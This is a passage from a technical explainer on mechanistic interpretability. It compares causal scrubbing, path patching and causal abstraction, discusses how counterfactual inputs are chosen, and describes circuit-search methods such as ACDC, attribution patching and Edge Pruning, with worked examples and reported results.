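The previous step showed that the first term on the right is already as large as possible, and the lemma fixes the second. The third term is the information that u and w give about each other once v is known, which can't be negative. Scrubbing draws u and w independently given v, so this term is zero and the total is at its maximum. If there are finitely many possible inputs, only one distribution reaches that maximum.

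In the two-branch example, a uniform choice from all 10⁶ pairs has an entropy of 19.93 bits, and a uniform choice from the 500,000 allowed pairs has 18.93 bits. The claim about the bit therefore lowers the entropy by exactly one bit. Scrubbing keeps the correlations stated in the explanation and removes all the others.

### Where the test becomes too expensive or too weak

Computing a single scrubbed output can take time exponential in the size of the explanation, because the procedure follows every path separately. In a chain of blocks that a path can enter or skip, each extra block doubles the number of paths, so an explanation that includes 20 blocks and all their connections has more than a million paths. Path patching avoids this because it uses only two inputs, which leaves far fewer distinct values to compute.

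The opposite problem is a shortage of data. Suppose a researcher believes that any texts with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain surname at positions 13, 46 and 234 can replace one another. *Causal scrubbing* notes that web text probably contains only one such sequence. The only permitted replacement is then the original, so the test can't fail. Continuous features cause the same problem. If a component measures a quantity to many decimal places, there may be no two inputs with exactly the same value, and scrubbing doesn't allow approximate matches. Chan and colleagues experimented with a version that permits approximate swaps with different probabilities, but they hadn't settled how to combine two such hypotheses.

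### Two detectors that always agree

Mixing inputs can lead a test to reject a claim that holds for every input in the dataset. Suppose a network has two detectors, a and b, and outputs a AND b. In a dataset of 1,000 ordinary inputs, both detectors are on for 500 and both are off for the other 500. The output therefore always equals a, so the claim "only a matters" predicts it correctly on every ordinary input.

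To test this claim, path patching computes a on x_r and b on x_c. If the two inputs are independent, each row of this table occurs a quarter of the time.

| a on x_r | b on x_c | Ordinary output on x_r | Patched output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is wrong, so the claim fails on 250,000 of the million pairs. Those failures all come from a combination that the dataset never contains.

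Causal scrubbing lets the researcher repair the claim by adding that b matters, but only through whether b is on or off. The input for b must then give b the same on/off value as x_r does. This leaves 500,000 pairs, and the output is right on all of them. The test is still informative because the swaps change everything else about b's input. If b also passed on the length of the text, for example, and the output depended on that length, the swaps could reveal it.

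Path patching can't express this claim. If b is on the list of important paths, it receives x_r itself, and the test passes only because it has become an ordinary run.

| Claim about b | Pairs allowed | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't matter | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| It matters only through one bit | 500,000 | 0 |
| Everything about its input matters | 1,000 | 0 |

A researcher using path patching could instead restrict the dataset to pairs in which b has the same value on both inputs. With only one unimportant path, this gives the same 500,000 pairs. In a larger network, the restriction would apply to every unimportant path, because they all share x_c. The information about b would also be implicit in the choice of data rather than stated in the hypothesis.

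### How unnatural values arise

The failure in the second row begins with two values that are each normal but never occur together in the dataset. A later node can then combine them into a value that no single input would give it.

The AND network can itself show both steps. For values of 0 and 1,

a AND b = a − max(0, a − b).

A network could compute the output in this form, with one unit for the second term. On every ordinary input, a equals b, so the unit outputs 0. When a is 1 and b is 0, the unit outputs 1 and cancels a. An unnatural combination of two ordinary values has then pushed a single unit outside its ordinary range, and the unit passes that value on.

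Written this way, the network looks very much like one in which only a matters, with an added unit that is never active. It is also an example of what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. Rejecting "only a matters" is therefore correct about what the network would do if the detectors ever disagreed, but misleading about what produces its output on this dataset.

An unnatural state may change a network's output only in some contexts. In one of Grant and colleagues' toy networks, a patch leaves a normally silent unit active, and the network still predicts class A as intended. But the unit also brings class C closer to its threshold, so the prediction changes to C if a context-dependent signal rises above 0.75. Without the patch, no value of that signal below 1 would change the prediction to C. An experimenter who tested only contexts with a weak signal would conclude that the patch was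 harmless.

### Which explanations each method accepts

Causal scrubbing changes only the network, while an older approach changes the network and the explanation together. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an interchange intervention as fixing some variables to the values they would have on other inputs. To test an explanation, the researcher makes matching interventions in the network and the explanation and checks whether the outputs agree. In the example with three numbers, one could give A the value it has on an input whose first number is 2, set the explanation's first check to "false", and see whether the network's answer changes as the explanation predicts. The paper describes path patching in terms of recursive interchange interventions, in which a variable can take a value that results from an earlier intervention.

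Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both approximate a stricter standard, causal abstraction. An explanation is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating every value into the explanation's terms always gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the explanation. Checking this directly requires a translation for each internal value. The two methods avoid the translation by comparing only outputs, so some explanations pass each method's test without being causal abstractions.

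| Explanation | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node simply stores all its inputs | Reject | Accepts | Rejects |
| Includes an invented mechanism with no effect on the output | Accept | Accepts | Rejects |
| Names one of two identical mechanisms whose results the network averages | Reject | Rejects | Rejects |
| Fails only when more paths receive different inputs than the original graph allows | Accept | Can reject | Can accept |

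The top row shows the identity explanation, which has a node for every node of the network, each passing on everything it receives. Causal scrubbing always accepts this explanation because, when every node carries all the information about its input, no other input is equivalent. There are then no swaps to make, so the scrubbed network is the same as the original. Interchange interventions reject the explanation because it never calculates an answer to compare with the network's.

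The invented mechanism passes both practical tests because neither checks intermediate values. In the extreme case where a network's output is constant, the explanation can describe any mechanism upstream of it and still pass. Duplicated mechanisms lead to a different disagreement. An explanation that names just one of the copies often passes under locally consistent abstraction, which compares each node only with its immediate inputs.

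An explanation that meets the full definition also passes a test with interchange interventions. Passing interchange interventions doesn't seem to guarantee passing causal scrubbing, or the reverse, because each test accepts some explanations that the other rejects. The two tests also differ in running time. One interchange intervention on the original graph takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but there are exponentially many possible interventions, and nobody has shown how large a sample is enough.

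The number of components changed at once also matters. Suppose a network takes a majority vote among five identical detectors. Reversing one detector's output never changes the result, so an experimenter who alters them one at a time can't tell whether an explanation describes any of them correctly. Early versions of the interchange method had this weakness, but later versions allow several interventions at once.

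### How strict a test should be

The case for making every allowed swap is that the explanation implies the network's behaviour won't change. A researcher who says that two inputs are equivalent at a node is predicting that the network will behave the same with either, and a researcher who makes several such claims is predicting the same when all the swaps are made together. If the behaviour changes, something in the explanation must be wrong. *Causal scrubbing* compares a hypothesis to an "intervention blacklist" because any swap the researcher hasn't ruled out can be tested.

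The converse doesn't follow, since a false explanation can make a true prediction. Maximum entropy isn't the hardest test for every explanation, because removing a correlation can improve a network's performance. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an example in which a model has to predict the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. Half the questions are easy and the rest are hard.

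| Question | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model's best strategy is to guess on easy questions and say "I don't know" on hard ones, which earns 0.25 points on average. Suppose a researcher tests the false hypothesis that the model outputs its guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. On a hard question, scrubbing can substitute any question that has the same output under the hypothesis. Half the time this is an easy question on which the model guesses the right bit, and the run earns 10 points. Hard questions therefore average 5 points. Easy ones fall from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of their guesses turn into "I don't know", and the overall average rises to 2.625. A researcher who only checked whether the model's performance had survived would count this as support for the false hypothesis.

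Noise can produce the same kind of error on a smaller scale. If an explanation splits a random error into two equal halves, and the halves come from different inputs, their sum has half the variance of the original error. The scrubbed network then looks more accurate than the real one, which can hide a loss of accuracy elsewhere.

One remedy is to look for the worst allowed swap. In the appendix's version, an opponent adds details to the explanation, and a swap goes ahead only if both the original explanation and the additions permit it. In the guessing game, the opponent would specify that the question's difficulty matters. Hard questions could then replace only hard questions, and the average would return to 0.25, showing that the claim is false. For the agreeing detectors, the search would select inputs on which b has the wrong value. Chan and colleagues didn't solve the case in which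 the opponent wants to redraw the network's graph in a way incompatible with the original explanation.

A published circuit's worst case can be far from its average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) measured how much the predictions of circuits differed from those of the full models on a million pairs of inputs. Even with the pairs matched as in the original studies, the worst result was 15.47 standard deviations from the mean for indirect object identification and 9.97 for a task about Python documentation. The largest of a million draws from a normal distribution is expected to be about five. The worst prompts for indirect object identification looked unremarkable and the full model answered them correctly, but the circuit confidently repeated the subject or gave a name from the replacement input. A circuit for completing a date range with a later year did very well even in the worst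 case. On its ten worst inputs, all the most likely answers were permissible.

A sample can't establish that there isn't an even worse pair. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. They call a circuit C patching-robust if, for each reference input x and every set of values α that the components outside C can take on any input in a continuous region,

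‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ.

Here f_G is the full network, f_C(x | α) is the circuit with the outside components fixed at α, and δ is the permitted error. To check this, they join two copies of the network. One copy runs on an arbitrary input z from the region and passes the values of its outside components to the other, which runs the circuit on x. A verification program then bounds the error for all z at once.

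They used four sets of images to compare this method with two standard searches, which replaced the values outside the circuit with zeros or means. The table gives the share of circuits that stayed within the permitted error over the whole region.

| Images | Zeros | Means | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% |
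| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% |

The verified circuits were about the same size as the others, so the guarantee didn't depend on including much more of the network. Each one took about 90 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with a tenth of a second for the others, and the method doesn't yet scale to large language models. The values outside the circuit also all come from one input z, as in path patching, so even this proof doesn't cover the n^N mixed inputs.

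Hadad and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, adding components to a robust circuit never breaks it. One condition is that combining some of the network's values on one input with the rest of its values on another always gives a state that some input produces. The agreeing detectors violate this, since no input turns a on and b off.

Other researchers would rather preserve natural correlations than test what happens without them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls it "spoofing" when a replacement value gives the rest of the network false information instead of only removing information. This happens when b is off and a is on, because the AND then receives a false signal that the pattern is absent. One response is to choose replacement inputs that share relevant features with x_r, so that the values remain consistent. Optimal ablation instead uses the constant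 that does the least damage. For b that constant is 1, since a AND 1 is always a. The claim "only a matters" then passes with no errors. With independent inputs it fails a quarter of the time, and when an opponent picks the worst swap it fails on every input that switches a on.

A replacement chosen for its effect on the output can hide a real dependence, and here it hides the fact that the network would respond to b. Grant and colleagues try to keep values natural without choosing them for their effect on the output. They use a method that learns which directions in a network's activations carry a given variable, and they add a penalty when a patched activation is far from the average natural activation with the same variable values. In a synthetic test with two variables, the penalty reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches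 had the intended effect slightly more often. Alignments between directions and variables also transferred better to classes held out from training when the distance was smaller. They caution that a small distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Strict tests have not become widely used. In a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, one of its developers said this was because the method is troublesome to implement and gives explanations poor scores, which they thought were deserved. They had concluded that very faithful explanations of realistic models were unachievable, and recommended judging work on model internals by its practical results instead. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, and that an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up when tested with it.

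How strict a test should be depends partly on what the explanation is for. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using explanations to notice when a network starts producing a familiar behaviour in an unfamiliar way. For the AND network, someone with this aim might prefer the explanation "only a matters". It is correct while the detectors agree and fails on the first input that switches on a but not b, which is when that person would want a warning. A stricter test would have required the explanation to include b, and it would then have predicted the new output correctly and given no warning.

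## Choosing the counterfactual inputs

The inputs that supplied the value of b determined whether the claim "only a matters" held for the AND network. In a language model, the researcher also chooses the inputs that serve as x_c, and this choice determines which components a test can detect. The researcher can use a contrastive pair, in which x_r and x_c differ in one chosen respect, or draw both from realistic text, so that they differ in almost everything.

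### What a pair keeps fixed

Patching a component with output h changes the network's state by h(x_c) − h(x_r). If h responds only to content that the two inputs share, this difference is zero for every pair. Patching then can't change the model's output, so the component appears unimportant even if the model needs it to produce the behaviour.

Suppose a model's score for a name is g × d, where g is 1 if the sentence calls for a name next and 0 if it doesn't, and d depends on which name occurs twice. If x_r and x_c both call for a name, patching g from one to the other leaves it at 1. A circuit without g therefore passes the test, even though setting g to 0 would make every name's score 0, because the test detects only what makes the output differ between x_r and x_c.

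Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change an indirect-object prompt. The table shows these changes applied to a prompt with the names Mary, John and John, in that order, and the answer Mary.

| Names in x_c | Answer to x_c | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Both the identity and the position of the indirect object |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Its identity, but not its position |
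| John, Mary, John | Mary | Its position, but not its identity |
| Mary, John, Kate | None | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice, Tom, Kate | None | Everything about the names |

The first three versions all repeat a name, so a head that only signals that some name occurs twice would appear unimportant when tested with them. All five versions keep the rest of the sentence, so none of them can be used to find out how the model predicts that a name comes next.

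*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a task for circuit discovery as a set of minimal pairs plus a metric, so the same questions can produce more than one task. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions with two kinds of counterfactual. One swaps the correct answer's symbol, which can reveal components that track the symbol, and the other swaps the answer's content, which can reveal components that track the content.

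A token shared by both inputs can also hide how a model selects a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained small transformers on two rules, with a cue at the start of each prompt to indicate which one applied. One cue meant copying a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other meant recalling one from a memorized table. The counterfactual inputs kept the cue and changed the other tokens. The search found clearly different circuits for the two rules, with 73 to 91 edges for copying and 29 to 47 for recall. But a component that only reads the cue has the same output on x_r and x_c, so neither circuit has to include it. These pairs can therefore show how the model carries out each rule without showing how it chooses between them.

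### For and against contrastive pairs

The main advantage of a contrastive pair is that it tests the effect of a specific difference between two inputs. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs with the same format and length, so that any change in the output must come from the edited fact or rule. Pairs can also reveal specialized components. *APP* (2025) reports that a general method for pruning networks often removed heads essential to the task, because those heads respond only to particular inputs. It adds contrastive pairs to the pruning step to identify these heads.

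Similar inputs also keep the patched network closer to its normal states. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that replacing values with zeros or means can lead a search to components that compensate for the damage, instead of those the model ordinarily uses. It recommends changing a few tokens, such as the gender of a pronoun, without changing the input's length. The replaced values then push the output towards a specific wrong answer, so the circuit has to contain the components that distinguish that answer from the right one.

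The disadvantage is that such pairs are hard to build, because each edit must change one feature, leave the rest of the text intact and keep every token in the same position. This is easy with a template whose names are all one token long, but ordinary text seldom allows it. The schemas of Haklay and colleagues relax the equal-length requirement, but only for prompts whose parts come in the same order.

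*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) avoids the length requirement in another way. It holds the model's response fixed, varies the prompt before it, and swaps activations at matching positions in the response, so the prompts can have different lengths. In tests on two models, patching tokens chosen for their influence moved the output towards the counterfactual 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. This method works when the prompt's effect is visible in a shared response, but it doesn't align positions within the prompts.

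Templates can also limit the result. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M use different circuits for different templates of the same task. The paper suggests that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

Because each pair varies only one feature, a researcher may need several sets of pairs for one mechanism. In the toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", replacing both words can't show which component depends on which word. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two more sets, one replacing only "Nobel" and one replacing only "Peace".

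### Whether there is a number, or which number

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-" to study which heads in GPT-2 small use the value of N. They suspected that head 6.1, like 5.6, only helps the model recognize that a number is present. The result for head 5.6 depended on whether x_c contained noise or another number. Without any replacement, the probability of a numerical continuation was 88.1%.

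The table also gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered predictions are from the original ones and is zero if the two are identical. The second KL column covers only numerical continuations.

| Heads replaced | Source of x_c | KL, all continuations | KL, numbers only | Probability of a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Noise | 0.025 | 0.006 | 82.5% |
| 5.6 | Another number | 0.011 | 0.008 | 88.0% |
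| 6.1 | Noise | 0.017 | 0.004 | 83.9% |
| 6.1 | Another number | 0.003 | 0.002 | 88.3% |
| All heads | Noise | 2.328 | 0.883 | 26.9% |
| All heads | Another number | 3.108 | 3.393 | 88.1% |

For a single prompt, the total divergence splits into three parts. If p is the original probability of a number, then

KL = KL(number or not) + p × KL(which number) + (1 − p) × KL(which other token).

Applying this to the averages for head 5.6, with p at about 0.88, roughly shows what each replacement changed. The choice among numbers accounts for about a fifth of the effect when the replacement is noise, but nearly two-thirds when it is another number.

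This difference fits the suspicion that the head helps the model recognize a number. A researcher who used only noise to look for heads that handle the value of N would probably overstate the role of heads 5.6 and 6.1. Someone who only swapped numbers could not find out how the model recognizes a number. When every head received another number, the model's choice among numbers changed drastically, but the probability of a number stayed at 88.1%.

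The noisy result is harder to interpret because the altered input may not correspond to any token the model has seen. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that noise made more heads appear important. They thought the noise might do this by moving activations further from normal, but they had no ground truth to show which result was more accurate. A contrastive pair that replaces the number with an ordinary word could test recognition more cleanly.

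### Induction in ordinary text

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took the opposite approach in their study of induction. They took 100,000 passages that the model had not seen in training from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and used the first 300 tokens of each. For each passage, x_c was another passage drawn at random, so the two would usually differ in topic, wording and grammar. The researchers measured the effect on every token instead of selecting places where induction should occur.

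The model had two layers of eight heads each, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were its induction heads. The test concerned only the paths through these two heads. All other paths still received x_r, so the explanation didn't have to cover the rest of the model's language processing. Giving every path through the two heads an unrelated passage changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. That change is scored as 0%, and a score of 100% means that the loss stays the same on every token.

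The textbook account includes separate claims about an induction head's value, query and key. The table lists each claim's score before and after the first correction.

| Explanation | Value | Query | Key | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With the token as transformed by first-layer heads | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

 

For the first correction, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues let the induction heads also read the token as transformed by first-layer heads, which added eight paths for each input. The value and query scores rose by more than 20 points, but the key score rose only slightly. For the key, they had also removed the early head's access to tokens further back, so the small gain suggested that those tokens were useful.

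This led to the second correction, which let the query and key depend on more of the preceding text. One first-layer head, 0.6, attends to several recent tokens, which could let an induction head match a longer phrase. In "I missed you so bad I missed you so", for example, it could match "missed you so" instead of only "so". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that three tokens was the shortest window that worked well. The overall score rose to 55.2%.

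To find what was still missing, they marked the tokens on which the patched model did better or worse than the original. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the patched model had a higher loss on repeated pieces of names, such as "Bat" and "Newport", even where the preceding words didn't match. They proposed that head 1.5 has a second behaviour, which they called parroting, where it raises the probability of words that have already appeared. It could do this by attending to earlier tokens in proportion to how often such tokens recur, and then copying them.

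They checked this idea on two subsets of the tokens. The explanation with longer matches accounted for about 76% of the effect where induction was helpful, but only about 46% on repeats of less common tokens. Head 1.5 also attended repeatedly to words such as "Brazil" and "UFC" in different contexts. To repeat a word, the head needs information about which word it is, so they let its key depend on the earlier token itself. This raised the overall score by 18.3 points, to 73.5%.

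A contrastive pair could easily have missed parroting. Suppose x_r is "I missed you so bad I missed you so" and x_c is "I missed you too bad I missed you so". The word "bad" appears in both, but it follows "so" only in x_r. A general tendency to repeat "bad" would be much the same on the two inputs, so a circuit could omit it and still pass. That is an advantage for someone studying only induction, but a serious omission for someone who wants to know what head 1.5 does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) pursues this second aim on a smaller scale. It examines what a single weight does across the full training distribution, because one weight can take part in many circuits.

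### Why unrelated inputs enlarge a circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that resampling, like mean ablation, leaves in place whatever is constant across the chosen inputs, including the grammar of the sentence when the prompts all come from one template. If the inputs are unrelated passages, the components outside the circuit no longer supply this information. A circuit for the whole behaviour then has to include the components that supply it, and these may have little to do with the researcher's question.

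Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept their induction explanation manageable by testing only part of the network. A contrastive pair limits the inputs instead. Without either restriction, a circuit that explains next-token prediction on web text would have to include much of the model.

The size of the change can matter even when the task stays the same. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied ESM-3, a model that predicts hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Each sequence contained a segment that occurred twice, and the model could fill a gap in one copy by consulting the other. They built counterfactuals by altering the intact copy in four ways:

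- replacing every amino acid with a biochemically similar one
- replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones
- shuffling their order
- masking the whole segment.

The similar replacements gave the smallest circuits at every level of faithfulness, although on exact repeats the dissimilar ones did about as well at the 85% level. The other circuits contained most of the same components and added more. Circuits found with one kind of counterfactual scored about as well when tested with another. In this case, the choice of counterfactual affected how many extra components the search included more than which mechanism it found.

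*CircuitSteer* (2026) looks for circuits by comparing target prompts with a contrast set, and tests them by using them to steer the model's behaviour. On a toxicity task, replacing the original contrast set with OpenWebText produced a circuit whose edge overlap with the original was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical circuits. Steering still worked similarly. On a task about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the search failed when the contrast set was ordinary text. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions and the ordinary text was not, so the comparison couldn't separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format.

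Broader data can also combine several mechanisms in one circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, then searched for a single circuit containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes, but each scored 0.12 or less on the other task. The mixed circuit shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. Its high scores did not reveal that it contained two largely different mechanisms.

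Rai and colleagues therefore recommend grouping examples before searching for circuits. They cluster the examples by which edges seem to matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. The groups are hypotheses about where the mechanism changes, and a researcher still has to test them.

### Matching the inputs to the claim

Researchers should choose x_c based on the claim they want to make. The table shows which claims a good result supports when everything outside the circuit receives replacement values.

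| Source of replacement values | What the replacement changes | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit of x_r | One chosen feature | The circuit carries the effect of that feature when the rest of the prompt stays fixed |
| Another prompt from the same template | The words that fill the template | The circuit carries what those words contribute within this template |
| Unrelated text | Nearly all content | The circuit carries the content that the behaviour depends on, including general language processing |
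| Mean over a dataset | Whatever varies across that dataset | The circuit is sufficient when other components supply only their average values |

Each claim applies only to the inputs used to test it. Even a counterfactual input made of unrelated text may share something with the original. In the induction study, for example, both passages used the same token positions, so the explanation didn't have to include how the model represents position.

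Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring a network with narrow changes to the input, which help identify what a particular component tracks. Confirming a circuit requires broader changes. For example, if a circuit is supposed to detect a repeated name, some counterfactual inputs must have no repeated name.

Researchers should also check that an edit has the intended effect. Pomerants and colleagues kept only sequences for which the counterfactual changed the model's prediction. As a control, they made the same alterations to another segment at the same distance from the gap. These did far less damage, which indicated that the model depended on the repeated segment and that the effect wasn't caused by just any nearby change. Altering only 20% of the repeated segment had a weaker effect, so a very small edit may leave too much of the original signal in place.

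Balanced prompts can help remove influences the researcher doesn't want to study. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discuss questions of the form "Which animal is bigger, [animal1] or [animal2]?" A component might favour an answer just because the animal's name is common. If the dataset also contains each question with "smaller" in place of "bigger", this preference helps on one version and hurts on the other, so its effects cancel in the average. Including each question with the animals in both orders likewise cancels a preference for the name that appears later. But averaging can also cancel real errors in an explanation.

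Repeating a test with another kind of replacement is useful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros for its main experiments and repeats them with means over the counterfactual inputs. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of replacement on the 26-head circuit for indirect objects. On a scale where 1 matches the full model's average performance, the circuit scored 0.956 with means, 0.906 with constants chosen to do the least damage, and 0.644 with values from three-name prompts in the same template. One likely reason for the low score is that values from a single prompt make the other heads carry specific wrong names, while averaged values carry little information about any particular name.

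## Searching for a circuit with edge masks

After choosing the counterfactual inputs, a researcher still has to find the circuit's edges. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form about 10⁹⁷⁸⁰ possible circuits, which is too many to test, so search algorithms take shortcuts. Some remove edges one at a time, some estimate the importance of every edge at once, and others learn a number for each edge. The choice of algorithm affects which edges a search can find, even with the same model and inputs.

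### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, is a greedy search. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges in turn, gives each one its value from x_c, and measures how far the output moves from the full model's. If H is the graph that remains and D is the average KL divergence from the full model G, ACDC deletes an edge when

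D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ.

The researcher chooses the threshold τ. Deletions are permanent, so ACDC tests each edge in a network that already lacks the edges it deleted earlier.

When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 small's completion of date ranges, it kept 68 edges, all of which other researchers had already found by hand. ACDC's results depend heavily on the threshold and the metric. The table shows three runs on a four-layer model that fills in argument names in Python documentation. The full model has 1,377 edges and an average logit difference of 0.48 in favour of the right name.

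| Metric used in the search | Threshold | Edges kept | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| KL divergence | 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Logit difference | 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The 34-edge circuit contains five of the eight heads in a circuit found by hand, but on average it favours a wrong name.

A search that optimizes the logit difference also misses components that work against the right answer. Deleting a Negative Name Mover raises the logit difference, so the deletion looks harmless. Even when it used KL divergence instead, ACDC kept these heads only at very small thresholds. The order of the tests can matter too, since ACDC did better on an induction task when it went through the heads of each layer in increasing order.

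Testing edges one at a time also goes wrong when two edges cancel, for example when one carries x to the output and another carries −x. ACDC keeps both because deleting either one alone changes the output a lot.

ACDC is also slow, because it needs at least one run of the network for every edge. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC took over five hours on 200 examples and over eleven hours on 400.

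### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Haklay and colleagues extended to separate positions, replaces these tests with one calculation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derive its scores by approximating the metric L as a straight line in e, the value on an edge:

L(e_c) ≈ L(e_r) + (e_c − e_r) · ∂L/∂e.

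Here e_r and e_c are the edge's values on x_r and x_c, and the derivative is evaluated at e_r. The second term on the right is the edge's score. Scoring every edge takes only one run on each input and one backward pass, which computes all the derivatives. The circuit consists of the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

The approximation can be poor. On the documentation task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of actual patches and were roughly twice as large as those effects. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. Syed and colleagues improved the result on the documentation task by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

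A straight line fails completely where the metric is flat. KL divergence from the full model is zero before any replacement, and zero is its minimum, so every derivative there is also zero and EAP can't use it. The same thing can happen inside the network. A unit can compute "a or b" as

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b).

When a and b are both 1, a small change in either has no effect, so EAP gives both edges a score of zero.

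*Have Faith in Faithfulness* addresses this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages derivatives at several points between two inputs. Let E_r and E_c be the token embeddings of x_r and x_c. The new method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from u to v as

(z_u(x_c) − z_u(x_r)) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇_v L(E_c + (k/m)(E_r − E_c)), with k running from 1 to m.

The paper uses m = 5. In the "a or b" example, suppose both signals are 1 on x_r and 0 on x_c, and rise in proportion to the blend. At the five points, a = b = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The derivative is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so EAP-IG gives both edges a score of size 0.4, even though patching either one alone would change nothing. The drawback is that EAP-IG takes derivatives at embeddings that no text produces, such as a point between "John" and "Kate".

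On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. The gap was largest on subject–verb agreement and on naming the category a thing belongs to. For agreement, EAP's circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges were completely unfaithful, partly because many of the edges it chose weren't connected to the input. On identifying indirect objects, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on actual patches quickly passed 80%.

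### Learning a number for each edge

ACDC and EAP both judge edges individually. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, adjusts all the edges together. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns an edge mask, with a number z_ji between 0 and 1 for the edge from node j to node i. The output of node i becomes

y_i = f_i( Σⱼ [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ] ).

The sum covers all nodes upstream of i, including the input embedding. The current value y_j comes from the masked run, so it may already include the effects of replacements further upstream. The counterfactual value ỹ_j comes from an ordinary run on x_c. The edge carries y_j when z_ji = 1 and ỹ_j when z_ji = 0. Because each node now reads its own mixture, the program has to store every earlier output separately instead of keeping one running total, which takes more memory.

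The aim is to make the circuit's predictions match the full model's while using few edges:

minimize the average of D(G(x_r) ‖ C(x_r, x_c)), subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c.

Here |C| and |G| are the numbers of edges in the circuit and the full graph, and c is the sparsity the researcher wants, such as 0.97. To apply gradient descent, Bhaskar and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty:

loss = KL divergence + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

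The current sparsity is s, and the target sparsity t rises during training. The program changes the masks to lower the loss while changing λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the penalty grows if sparsity falls behind the target. A second set of masks switches whole nodes off. Without this second set, training had trouble reaching high sparsity.

Each mask value also has a random component. The program draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

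q = σ(⅔ · log(u/(1 − u)) + log α), z = min(1, max(0, 1.2q − 0.1)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the program learns a value of log α for each edge. The second formula stretches this range slightly at both ends, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, which makes values of exactly 0 and 1 common.

After training, some masks still have values between 0 and 1, so the program rounds them to 0 or 1. It chooses the threshold so that the fraction of masks rounded up to 1 matches the average mask value. For example, if the average is 0.03, 3% of the masks become 1. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

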